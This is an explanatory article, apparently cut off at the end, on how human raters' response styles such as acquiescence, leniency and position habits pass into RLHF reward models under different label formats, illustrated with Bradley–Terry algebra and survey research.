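# How rater acquiescence and other response styles affect reward models

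## How human judgements become a reward, and what a response style is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters, most of them paid contractors, read a model's answers and either score them one at a time or say which of two is better. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, to match the raters' judgements as closely as possible. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model until the reward model gives its answers high numbers.

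Some raters say yes readily, some keep to the middle of any scale, and some mark harder than their colleagues. Survey researchers call a tendency to favour certain answer options, whatever the question, a response style, and they have studied such styles for about eighty years. Few people have looked for them directly in the data used to train reward models, so most of the evidence comes from questionnaires. The effect of response styles on rewards is often inferred from a formula rather than measured in an experiment.

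### From judgement to reward

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents of six language model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) and found that all six use the same basic routine, in which raters rank two or more answers to the same prompt. Other developers ask raters to score single answers. Each kind of judgement has its own loss, the quantity that training minimises.

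A regression reward model predicts the score that raters gave to a single answer. Its loss is the squared error:

loss = (r − s)²

Here s is the raters' score and r is the number the model returns. Suppose a rater gives an answer 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the model returns 3.2. The loss is (s − r)² = 0.8² = 0.64. If the model had returned 3.9, the loss would have been 0.01. If three raters give the same answer 3, 4 and 5, the total loss is smallest when the model returns their average, 4. A regression reward model therefore learns the average score. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA trained models of this kind on scores for helpfulness and four other qualities.

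Comparisons need a different formula. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952, and it became, in the words of the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, "the backbone of reward modeling". The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The loss for one comparison is

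loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to the answer the rater chose and 0.5 to the other. The difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the rater had chosen the other answer, the difference would be −1 and the loss 1.31, and training would adjust the difference almost three times as strongly. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would produce the same loss. When many raters disagree about one pair, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability of A equals the share of raters who chose A. If seven in ten choose A, the loss is smallest when A's reward is about 0.85 higher, since σ(0.85) is 0.70.

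With the reward model in hand, the developer has the language model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the language model to raise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. No rater takes part in this step. If the reward model has learned a habit from its raters, the language model trains on that habit too. Several later projects, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2, use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not need a separate reward model because it puts the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss. DPO still applies the same formula to raters' comparisons, so their habits can still affect the language model.

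### The questions that raters answer

Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, that the largest choice in collecting such data is between ratings of single answers and rankings of several. Common practice is to train on rankings and keep ratings as extra information. Several formats fall between these two, and the answers raters give often differ from the data that reaches the reward model.

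| Data | What raters do | What the reward model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | Score each of 4 to 9 answers from 1 to 7, answer yes/no questions about each, then rank them | Every pair from the ranking, minus ties |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Choose between two answers on an 8-point scale of preference | The winner only; pairs with the weakest preference drop out |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | Choose one of two answers and one of four strengths of preference | The winner, with a wider gap for stronger preferences |
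| HelpSteer2 (NVIDIA) | Score two answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, then choose between them at one of three strengths | Averaged scores or averaged preferences, depending on the loss |

The InstructGPT row shows why one has to check separately how each label is used. InstructGPT's raters answered questions such as whether an answer gave harmful advice. Yes-saying could clearly affect these labels, but Chalkidis found no mention of any special use of them in fitting the reward model. Chat products add a cruder format, in which a user gives one answer a thumbs up or down.

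The format also determines what a rater can express. Raters for HelpSteer2 both scored and compared the same answers. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the comparisons still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues had left out an "equally good" option to discourage noncommittal answers, which made the comparison a forced choice. We can't tell from the 45.5% figure alone how much of it reflects finer judgement and how much results from having to choose.

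### What a response style is

The standard definition comes from the psychologist Delroy Paulhus, who in 1991 described response bias as a systematic tendency to answer questionnaire items "on some basis other than the specific item content". *Response biases*, a handbook chapter by Wetzel, Böhnke and Brown, quotes this definition and sorts the biases into kinds. Most of these kinds also apply, with little adjustment, to rating an AI's answers.

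Acquiescence is the tendency to answer yes, true or agree regardless of a question's content. An acquiescent rater says yes too often when asked "Does this answer follow the instruction?" and also when asked the reverse, "Does this answer ignore the instruction?" The opposite tendency, to answer no regardless of content, is called disacquiescence.

Extreme responding is the tendency to use the ends of a scale regardless of content. When asked "How helpful is this answer, from 1 to 5?", a rater with this style gives mostly 1s and 5s. Middle responding is the tendency to use the centre of the scale. When asked "How clear is this answer, from 1 to 7?", a rater with this style keeps choosing 4.

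Leniency is a rater's tendency to score everything higher than other raters do, and severity is the tendency to score everything lower. Two raters may rank three answers in the same order, but when asked "How good is this answer overall, from 1 to 7?" one gives them 5, 6 and 7 and the other gives them 3, 4 and 5. One high score is not enough to identify a lenient rater, because the answer may be good. Wetzel and colleagues point out that this requires several assessments by the same rater.

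Social desirability is the tendency to give the answer that others would approve of. Questionnaires test for it with statements such as "I always pick up my litter on the street", which few people can truthfully agree with. Similarly, a rater comparing two replies to a request for a crude joke may find the joke funny but still choose the polite refusal, because that is what a decent person is supposed to choose.

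Position habit is the tendency to pick the option shown first, or last, regardless of content. It can affect answers even when the only question is "Which is better, Response 1 or Response 2?"

Only acquiescence and the two scale habits are response styles in the narrow sense, meaning a preference for certain response categories. Social desirability differs because the rater has to read and understand the material before knowing which answer looks proper. Careless answering means answering without reading or weighing the material. It can look like a response style when someone ticks "agree" all the way down a page, but it can also produce a pattern that favours no option.

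A run of odd answers counts as a response style when the tendency holds across unrelated content and lasts over time. Zhang and Wang (2020), in *Validity of Three IRT Models for Measuring and Controlling Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles*, tested the first condition using a survey of 7,570 university students. They estimated each student's leaning towards extreme answers from nine questions about confidence in learning, then counted how often the same students chose the ends of the scale on sixty other questions, picked to have almost nothing in common. The two measures correlated at about 0.65. For middle responding, the correlation was 0.58 under one statistical model and 0.39 under another, so that habit is harder to measure.

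Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2010) compared nine accounts of how response styles might drift within a single questionnaire and concluded that acquiescence and extreme responding stay "largely but not completely consistent". In their review *Response Styles in Survey Research*, Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite one study that found all four main styles stable after one year and another that found acquiescence stable after four years.

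Their review also shows that response styles can create a spurious correlation or inflate a real one. Consumers' concern for health correlated at 0.28 with their ethnocentrism, for no obvious reason, but the correlation fell to 0.02 after the researchers controlled for response styles. The correlation between concern for health and concern for quality, which does make sense, also fell, from 0.40 to 0.20.

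### From response sets to low effort

Psychologists were counting extreme answers and agreements in test papers by the late 1930s. In 1946 Lee Cronbach named the phenomenon the response set. *Response Sets*, an encyclopedia article, gives his definition: a habit or temporary disposition that makes a person answer differently than they would if the same content came in another form. Under this definition, much of the cause is the form of the question. Later researchers attributed response styles to the person. Peterson, Rhi-Perez and Albaum, in *A cross-national comparison of extreme response style measures*, describe a field that first treated styles as measurement error and then for many years studied them as signs of personality.

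Leonard Rorer rejected the link between response styles and personality in 1965, and some of the evidence for it is circular because researchers measured personality with rating scales that response styles distort. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas think the findings on the stability of response styles may be enough to answer Rorer. But their review also shows that the setting matters, with telephone surveys drawing more agreement and more extreme answers than paper, web or face-to-face surveys. Response styles probably come partly from the rater and partly from the setting. The balance matters when collecting preference data, because a new answer format can remove a habit that the old format caused, but a habit that belongs to the rater may well remain.

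Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, examined the hypothesis that people often satisfice, meaning they give a satisfactory answer when the best one would take more thought or motivation than they have to spare. Answering a question well means understanding it, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement and fitting that judgement to the options. In weak satisficing, a person goes through all these steps carelessly. In strong satisficing, the person skips recall and judgement and takes a cue from the wording or layout. Krosnick uses satisficing, rather than personality or format alone, to explain why people agree with whatever statement they are given, take the first option that seems acceptable, and give a series of different things the same rating.

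If the account is right, these habits should get stronger as the task gets harder. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas knew of only two studies on mental load and response styles, and both found more agreement under heavier load. Preference rating is demanding by survey standards. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the conversation before the answers averages 2,638 characters and each answer averages 1,695, so a rater reads about 6,000 characters before making one choice. That is a reason to suspect satisficing among raters, though it doesn't show how much occurs. Raters for this dataset also had to justify each choice in a sentence or two, which may reduce satisficing.

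### What developers publish about raters

Finding a response style requires many answers from the same person, with an identifier linking them. Public preference data rarely provide this. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) observe in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major public datasets have either a single annotator for each item or one merged label. NVIDIA first released HelpSteer2 with only average scores and added the individual annotations later. Individual annotations show how much people disagree about an item, but to find styles, researchers must also know which annotations came from the same person.

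Developers publish little information about how they collect and use human judgements. Of the six model families that Chalkidis examined, only Claude has public preference data, about 160,000 comparisons from its earliest phase. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their early collection methods in some detail, then said less with each new model. OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain in their documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 how human judgements entered training, if they did. Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

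Some early papers reported their raters' age, sex and education, but this information is a poor substitute for individual raters' answers. In a Belgian sample that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite, demographic variables explained 1.4% to 8.3% of the variation in response styles, depending on the style.

Data cleaning hides more of the differences between raters. For each pair of answers in HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements out of up to five, averaged them, and discarded pairs where even those three differed widely. They then left out pairs whose average rounded to zero. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.878. This procedure will often remove a rater with an unusual habit, but it doesn't remove a habit that most raters share, because a shared habit looks like agreement. Some of what it removes is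 probably honest difference of opinion. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two datasets, including HelpSteer2, in which fewer than a quarter of the disagreements were plain annotation error.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a more favourable dataset, Community Alignment, in which 3,603 annotators in five countries followed their own opinions rather than a rubric. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, which is enough to detect strong habits but not mild ones. In two-way comparisons shown in shuffled order, 67 choices leave a standard error of about six percentage points on the share of times a person picks the first option, so someone who picks it 55% of the time would be indistinguishable from someone with no position habit.

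Without rater-level data, even an obvious pattern is ambiguous. HelpSteer2's raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether raters favoured the answer they read last or whether stronger models happened to supply more of the second answers. Similarly, in HelpSteer3, raters from one vendor, Scale AI, mostly called an answer "better", while those from another, Translated, gave far more hedged verdicts. The vendors may have trained their raters differently, but they also handled different prompts. Wang and colleagues note that Translated's prompts may have been easier, leaving smaller differences between the answers. Sending the same prompts to both vendors would separate the two explanations.

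## Which rater habits each answer format lets through

Even without rater-level data, one can work out on paper which habits a given kind of label is able to carry. A simple model of a rater is enough for most of the work:

score = slope_j × quality + offset_j + noise

Here j stands for the rater, and quality is how good the answer really is. The rater offset is the constant that rater j adds to every score, positive for a lenient rater and negative for a severe one. The rater slope is the factor by which rater j stretches or shrinks differences. It is above 1 for a rater who likes the ends of the scale and below 1 for one who keeps to the middle. Noise is whatever varies from one judgement to the next.

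Researchers in other fields have used this model for decades. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, trace both the offset-only version and the version with slopes through earlier work on correcting reviewers' scores, and warn that real reviewers often don't fit it. Survey researchers use a similar model for acquiescence. van Vlimmeren, Moors and Gelissen (2016), in *Clusters of cultures*, treat it as a constant that shifts all of a person's answers equally far towards "agree". They could separate acquiescence from actual belief because their questionnaire contained statements worded in opposite directions. On a rating scale where a higher number always means a better answer, acquiescence and leniency both appear as a positive offset, and the scores alone cannot separate them.

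### What is left of the rater in each label

Write q for quality. The model then gives the following for four common labels.

| Label | What determines it | Offset | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no on one answer | Yes if slope_j × q + offset_j + noise exceeds a cut-off | Stays | Stays |
| Average rating of one answer | mean slope × q + mean offset + mean noise | Stays, averaged over the raters who saw that answer | Stays, averaged |
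| Difference between one rater's two ratings | slope_j × (q_A − q_B) + noise | Cancels | Stays |
| Forced choice between two answers | A if slope_j × (q_A − q_B) + noise is above 0 | Cancels | Changes how reliably the better answer wins |

A rater's offset affects yes/no labels more than any other answer format. If the noise follows the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a yes is σ(slope × q + offset − cut-off). A rater with no offset says yes to a borderline answer half the time, a rater with an offset of +1 does so 73% of the time, and one with −1 does so 27% of the time. Raising the offset by 1 has the same effect as lowering the cut-off by 1, so yes/no labels alone can't distinguish a rater who agrees out of habit from one who has low standards.

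Psychologists who study perception use the term criterion bias for a tendency to favour "target" over "not the target" when judging single items. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* (Düvel and Kopiez, 2022) contrasts this with a forced choice, where people see two items at once and must say which one is the target. A forced choice prevents criterion bias because naming one item as the target rules out the other, but people can still favour the item on the left or the one that came first.

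The offset cancels because the same rater adds it to both scores:

score_A − score_B
= (slope_j × q_A + offset_j + noise_A) − (slope_j × q_B + offset_j + noise_B)
= slope_j × (q_A − q_B) + noise_A − noise_B

The slope does not cancel, but any positive slope keeps the sign of every difference, so apart from noise it leaves the rater's ranking unchanged. If answer A is better by 0.4, a rater with a slope of 1.5 puts it 0.6 ahead on average, and a rater with a slope of 0.5 puts it 0.2 ahead. The scale doesn't have to be a straight line. Wang and Shah allow a reviewer's scale to have any shape as long as better items get higher scores, so one reviewer's 0.2 can mean another's 0.1 while the first one's 0.3 means the other's 0.9. Each reviewer's ranking is still correct. The argument fails at a slope of zero, where the rater's scores have nothing to do with the answers.

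In a forced choice, a rater's slope determines how consistently they pick the better answer. With a true gap of 0.5, a rater with a slope of 2 picks the better answer 73% of the time, and a rater with a slope of 0.5 picks it 56% of the time. If equal numbers of their choices are pooled, the better answer wins about 65% of the time, which a Bradley–Terry model fits with a gap of 0.60. The learned gap is thus close to the true gap multiplied by the average slope of 1.25.

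Suppose a rater forms a noisy impression of each answer and then reports it on a stretched scale, so that the noise is stretched too. Stretching doesn't change which impression is higher, so in a forced choice this rater behaves like any other. Forced choices therefore remove a preference for the ends of the scale but still reflect real differences in how well raters tell good answers from bad. Ratings mix scale habits with these differences. Strength labels, which record how much better the chosen answer is, reintroduce a scale and the habits that come with it.

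### Where the cancellation is incomplete

Subtracting a rater's scores for two answers does not always remove the rater's offset, because scores are whole numbers and cannot go beyond the ends of the scale. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2013) describes a 1-to-5 rating as a noisy reading of true quality that the rater rounds to the nearest whole number. Suppose two answers have true quality 4.0 and 4.9. A strict rater with an offset of −0.6 arrives at 3.4 and 4.3 and writes down 3 and 4. A lenient rater with an offset of +0.8 arrives at 4.8 and 5.7 and writes down 5 for both, so subtracting the scores gives 0 and the difference in quality is lost.

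Lakshminarayanan and Teh decided against replacing the fixed cut-offs between categories with personal ones for each rater, because the data would then no longer determine the scale of the true scores.

Ratings lose the most information among the best answers, which are the ones a developer most wants to tell apart late in training. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) argues that, in scoring systems generally, single ratings give rough information quickly because they measure all items against the same reference point. But they separate the top items poorly, especially when the only options are like and dislike or when users overuse the ends of the scale. Comparisons between top items fill that gap, though each judgement costs more.

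Comparisons lose information too, because they don't record how good each answer is. In *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments*, Bürkner (2022) models a comparison as the difference between two hidden values, the same subtraction as above. He studies personality questionnaires, where the simplest way of scoring comparisons shows whether a person is more sociable than calm but not whether they are more sociable than someone else. Similarly, a rater who can only choose one of two answers can't report that both are terrible. A single binary choice also holds little information, so one needs many of them.

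Bürkner lists acquiescence, leniency and the two scale habits among the rating-scale biases that comparisons might remedy. Social desirability is harder to remedy this way. If one option looks more respectable than the other, almost everyone picks it when the stakes are high, whatever they privately think. In the model, respectability belongs to the answer rather than the rater, so it adds to q_A or q_B and remains after the subtraction.

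### When leniency reverses an order

Suppose answers P and Q have true quality 3.0 and 3.4. A lenient rater with an offset of +0.8 rates only P, and a strict rater with an offset of −0.6 rates only Q. With no noise and both slopes equal to 1, P gets 3.0 + 0.8 = 3.8 and Q gets 3.4 − 0.6 = 2.8. The worse answer scores one point higher, so a regression reward model trained on these labels would learn the wrong order.

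Now let both raters score both answers.

| | Lenient rater | Strict rater | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (true quality 3.0) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Q (true quality 3.4) | 4.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

Both means are 0.1 too high because the two offsets average to +0.1, but the gap of 0.4 is right. In surveys, the first case arises when researchers compare countries. Van Vlimmeren and colleagues explain that two countries with identical values will look different if people in one agree more readily, since each country's average includes only its own people's habit.

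Few projects can have every rater score every answer, but assigning answers to raters at random is a decent substitute. If a coin flip decides which rater scores which answer, Q comes out 1.0 behind half the time and 1.8 ahead (4.2 against 2.4) the other half. The average is a lead of 0.4, which is the true gap. Any one pair is very unreliable, but the errors balance across thousands of pairs, and a reward model that learns what good answers have in common will mostly average them away. Correcting for leniency this way requires extra data.

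The errors no longer balance out when the assignment of raters depends on some feature of the answers. Suppose the lenient rater scores 70% of the short answers and 30% of the long ones, and the strict rater scores the rest. Short answers then have an average offset of +0.38 and long answers one of −0.18. This gives short answers an advantage of 0.56, enough to outweigh the true difference between P and Q if P is short and Q is long. A regression reward model cannot tell that this advantage came from how raters were assigned.

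An imbalance in which raters score which answers is most harmful when answers to the same prompt go to different raters for a reason connected with the answers, such as which model wrote them or when they arrived. If instead a lenient team scores all the coding answers and a strict team scores all the poems, coding answers get higher rewards than poems, but the difference in leniency doesn't change the order of two answers to the same coding question.

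Evidence that this happens with real raters comes from machine translation. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, who marked errors as minor or major. Translators who scored the same material often produced quite different distributions of scores. From reading the data, Riley and colleagues suspect that most of the difference is leniency, since one translator may mark an error as minor where another marks it as major. They then simulated many evaluations by sampling from the ratings and counted how often a second evaluation reproduced every significant difference between translation systems that the first had found.

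With no limits on who rated what, a lenient rater could end up with most of one system's output. Giving each rater the same amount of work from every system made the rankings much more stable. Having the same rater score all systems' translations of the same text generally worked even better, and for English to German it roughly doubled the stability compared with no limits. Equal shares of each system's output are enough to balance a rater's constant leniency or harshness. The further gain from using the same text presumably comes from balancing habits that vary with the material, such as strictness about style in one subject area.

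Riley and colleagues also found that, for a fixed budget, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. This fits the idea that leniency is mostly noise once documents are assigned to raters fairly. However, their raters were trained experts, and a crowd of less experienced raters could well differ more from one another.

Even if nobody knows the offsets and each rater has seen only one answer, the scores are still of some use. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule for reading two such scores is guaranteed to beat a coin toss. But if raters were assigned to answers at random, a randomized rule always does. It picks the higher-scoring answer with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores. One version picks that answer with probability 75% when the gap is 1.0 and 82% when it is 1.8. For P and Q, it gives the right order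 25% of the time in the unlucky assignment and 82% of the time in the lucky one. That averages 54%, which is a weak basis for a reward. The rule works because the true difference between the answers widens the gap when the assignment is lucky and narrows it when it isn't. Rankings would not help here, because neither rater has a second answer to compare.

### A position habit in a forced choice

Describe a position habit as a push added to the first answer's side of the comparison:

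P(first chosen) = σ(q_first − q_second + push)

If the true gap between two answers is 0.5 and the push toward the first one is 1.0, raters choose the better answer with probability σ(0.5 + 1.0) = 0.82 when it comes first and σ(0.5 − 1.0) = 0.38 when it comes second. If the order is random, the better answer wins (0.82 + 0.38) / 2 = 0.60 of the time, compared with 0.62 without the push. A Bradley–Terry model with no term for position estimates a gap of about 0.40 from this 0.60 win rate. The estimate has the right sign but is about a fifth smaller than the true gap.

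If the better answer always comes first, it wins 82% of the time and the fitted gap is 1.5, three times the true gap. If it always comes second, the fitted gap is −0.5 and the ranking is reversed. The ranking reverses when the better answer comes first in fewer than about 28% of comparisons. A push is therefore like an offset in one respect: it does limited damage when the order is random, but becomes dangerous when the order is related to something about the answers.

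The shrinkage under random order is less obvious than the rest. One might expect the extra wins in the first slot to make up for the lost wins in the second, but they fall short because the S-shaped curve flattens towards its ends. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derive how much goes missing. Let D be the difference between the rates at which a rater picks the first and the second of two equally good answers. For small gaps, a model that ignores position then multiplies the true gap by about

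1 − D²

With a push of 1.0, a rater picks the first of two equal answers 73% of the time and the second 27%, so D is 0.46 and the factor is 0.79. That turns 0.5 into 0.39, close to the exact result above. The factor falls quickly as the habit gets stronger. If a rater picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and only 36% of the gap remains. Showing the same rater both orders and averaging the results gives the same average as random order, so it has no advantage here.

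Liu and colleagues checked the formula on language models acting as raters. They estimated each model's position habit on one set of prompts, then used other prompts to measure how much its apparent sensitivity to quality fell when they left position out of the fit. Across 15 models, the observed and predicted ratios correlated at 0.99 on a log scale. Nobody has run the same test on people, but the derivation doesn't depend on who is choosing.

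A rater who strongly favours the answer in one position looks like a rater who has trouble telling good answers from bad ones, because both make choices that depend only weakly on quality. A developer who drops raters for low sensitivity to quality may therefore lose people who judge well but favour one position.

Shrinkage does little harm when it is uniform, because it rescales all the rewards together, but it isn't always uniform. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines AI raters choosing between human-written and model-written texts, with each pair shown in both orders. The order decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices when the model-written text was one of its own product descriptions, against 26% when the description came from another model. This lowered the win rate of its own descriptions from 0.83 to 0.63. Such uneven shrinkage can change which of two preferences looks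 stronger without reversing either.

It is less clear how large the push is in people. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of judgements on answers in many languages, showed raters a random tenth of the comparisons again with the two options swapped. On average, their verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time. A push of 1.0 would probably produce less agreement than that unless most of the pairs differed greatly in quality.

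An interface can itself bias raters towards one answer. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,604 votes from programmers who saw two code suggestions, one above the other, while they worked. Accepting the upper one took one key, tab, while accepting the lower one took two, shift and tab. Chi and colleagues randomised the order to remove any bias towards the top, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model. By the argument above, randomising the order protects the ranking of the models but will tend to understate the gaps between them. The median vote took seven seconds, which Chi and colleagues interpreted as a sign that users looked at both suggestions.

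*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses the same votes but keeps only those for the second suggestion, because some users may accept the first without reading the other. In the model, with a gap of 0.5 and a push of 1.0, the better answer accounts for 67% of second-slot votes but only 57% of first-slot votes, so votes against the push are more informative. The filter also discards 72% of the votes in this example and leaves every winner in the second slot. A reward model trained on these pairs without reshuffling them would learn that the second answer wins.

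### Single ratings and preferences on the same material

The algebra assumes that a rater has one opinion of each answer and reports it in whatever format the task uses. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested a similar assumption in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They used 720 items from Anthropic's early preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, each with two replies. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course, trained them for an hour, and deliberately left "quality" undefined. Each annotator scored single replies from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a new order, compared the same replies in pairs, choosing A, B or neither and stating how large the difference was. Two people annotated every item.

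To compare the formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev also turned each person's two ratings into a preference for the reply with the higher score. One of their measures of agreement was weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Agreement between two annotators | Single ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| On the full scale (weighted kappa) | 0.48 | 0.43 |
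| On which reply is better (weighted kappa) | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Same verdict on which is better | 54% | 59% |
| Same verdict, or at least one had no preference | 86% | 81% |

Neither format is clearly better, and Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence for the common belief that preferences are better data. Turning ratings into preferences by subtraction removes offsets, so it should have raised agreement if offsets were the main cause of disagreement. Instead, agreement fell from 0.48 to 0.38. This is only weak evidence that the offsets were small, because subtraction can also lower agreement. It combines the noise of two ratings and removes whatever the two replies had in common, which two annotators could easily agree about.

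Comparing each person with themselves raises more doubt about the model. An annotator's preference matched the one implied by their own ratings in 60% of cases, hardly more often than two different people matched within the preference format. The same person did better on weighted kappa, at 0.50. The correlation between the two sets of signed differences was 0.55. The items that caused strong disagreement also mostly differed between formats, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical sets.

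Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that the two formats measure related but different things. Raters may also simply have been inconsistent, which the study can't rule out because nobody did the same task twice. An earlier result in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) gives some support to the first explanation. Annotators scored answers from 1 to 7, once with a single answer in view and once with two. The two sets of scores implied inconsistent orders in 58% of 500 comparisons. Because the scale was the same, the paper attributes the mismatch to people attending to different qualities when they can compare answers.

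In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. This is much higher than Dsouza and Kovatchev's 0.55, but the two figures were measured differently. Wang and colleagues' raters did both tasks in one sitting, with both answers in view, and raters who have just scored two answers 4 and 3 have good reason to prefer the one they gave a 4. The 0.90 also describes cleaned averages, while the 0.55 comes from individual judgements made at separate times.

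The separate sittings also help check whether raters favour a reply because of its position. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators preferred reply A in 43% of cases and reply B in 37%. This probably reflects better replies rather than a habit of picking the first, because the A replies also scored higher when each reply was rated on its own, with a top score of 5 in 23% of cases against 16% for B. In HelpSteer2, the second answer also had the higher helpfulness score more often, in 39.3% of pairs against 33.9% for the first. The check is much weaker there, because a rater who favoured the later answer could have favoured it in the scores too.

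Two studies outside language-model answers favour comparisons. In one, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings using both comparisons and ratings. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and criterion. Differences in leniency alone don't explain the gap, because adding a constant to an expert's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves that expert's ranking unchanged. The paper nevertheless presents comparisons as a remedy for experts using the scale differently. Ties may explain part of the gap, since each expert had only five scores to spread over 50 paintings.

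Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three translators judge each translation in three ways. For English to German, agreement was 0.235 when they marked errors in one translation at a time, 0.240 when they only chose the better of two, and 0.359 when they marked errors with both translations in view. Most of the gain for this language pair therefore came from marking errors side by side, since choosing alone added little. For Chinese to English, the three figures were closer together, at 0.218, 0.238 and 0.251.

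Wang and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a direct test on reward models, training a regression model and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on the same HelpSteer2 pairs. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, the regression model, trained on helpfulness scores, reached 93.0 and the Bradley–Terry model 91.5, so using ratings did not hold the regression model back. However, the same people had scored both answers in each pair, so a lenient rater would have raised both scores. The test is therefore weak evidence about ratings from raters who each see only one answer.

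## Acquiescence and careless answering

Yes/no labels include the full effect of a rater's tendency to say yes, so the strength of that tendency in ordinary people matters. Researchers can measure it by wording the same question in opposite directions and randomly assigning each person one version. The best recent test of this kind is by the political scientists Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025).

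### Asking the same question both ways

Hill and Roberts took 53 questions about rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts, many of them from other researchers' surveys, and wrote an opposite version of each. For example, some respondents were asked whether it was true that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and others whether it was true that he did not. Hill and Roberts randomized the version separately for each person and question. The study used six surveys in the United States and China, with thousands of respondents.

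A person counted as believing the original claim if they answered "true" to the original version or "false" to the reversed one. "Don't know" on either version counted as not believing the claim. If nobody acquiesces, the two versions should yield the same share of believers, apart from chance. If people lean towards "true", the original version yields too many believers and the reversed version too few.

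The original version yielded more believers for 52 of the 53 questions. Some gaps were tiny, but others were large enough to change a survey's conclusions.

| Claim | Believers, original wording | Believers, reversed wording |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI director told Congress about new Clinton emails in October 2016 | 64% | 22% |
| Trump refused in the third debate to say he would concede if he lost | 53% | 32% |
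| Candidates should accept the result even if they lose narrowly | 80% | 52% |
| People sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes count correctly | 24% | 12% |

Some of the reversed questions were not exact opposites of the originals. The reverse of the third claim was that candidates "need not" accept a narrow defeat, and someone could think both that they should and that they need not. Hill and Roberts therefore looked separately at 35 questions whose reversed version differed by little more than an added or removed "not". The bias averaged 8.9 points on these questions, slightly more than the 7.3 points on the rest. Paying people for correct answers didn't remove the bias either.

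Acquiescence does the most damage when the right answer is nearly always no, as with outlandish theories that few people believe. Many safety labels are like this, and the wording of the question determines which errors the reward model learns from. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are harmful, and 5% of labels come from people who say yes to anything while everyone else judges correctly. If the question is "Is this answer harmful?", raters flag all the harmful answers and also 5% of the harmless ones. They flag 6.9% of all answers, and only 29% of those are harmful. If the question is "Is this answer safe?", raters flag no harmless answers but miss 5% of the harmful ones.

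In the 2023 version of their results, Hill and Roberts found that the people who acquiesced most were those who had very conservative or very liberal views, were younger, or had less education or less skill with numbers. People also acquiesced more when a claim suited their politics. For the most widely reported fake stories, the link between a person's politics and their beliefs was 45% weaker under the reversed wording.

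### Careless respondents and the education link

The finding about education was wrong. The survey company had coded education as −3105 for 14 of the 2,055 respondents in one survey, and the analysis treated this as a real value on an eight-step scale. With those 14 people removed, acquiescence rose with education instead of falling. Hill and Roberts published a correction in 2025, and their main results still hold. They called the new result surprising because earlier research had found more acquiescence among less educated people.

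After spotting the error, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein looked for an explanation. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (2026), they repeated the experiment on the original survey platform, Lucid (now part of Cint), and on Bovitz–Forthright, a panel with a better record for response quality. Bovitz also keeps profiles of its members, so the researchers could check what people said about their education.

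| Survey | Respondents | Average acquiescence | Change per step of education |
|---|---|---|---|
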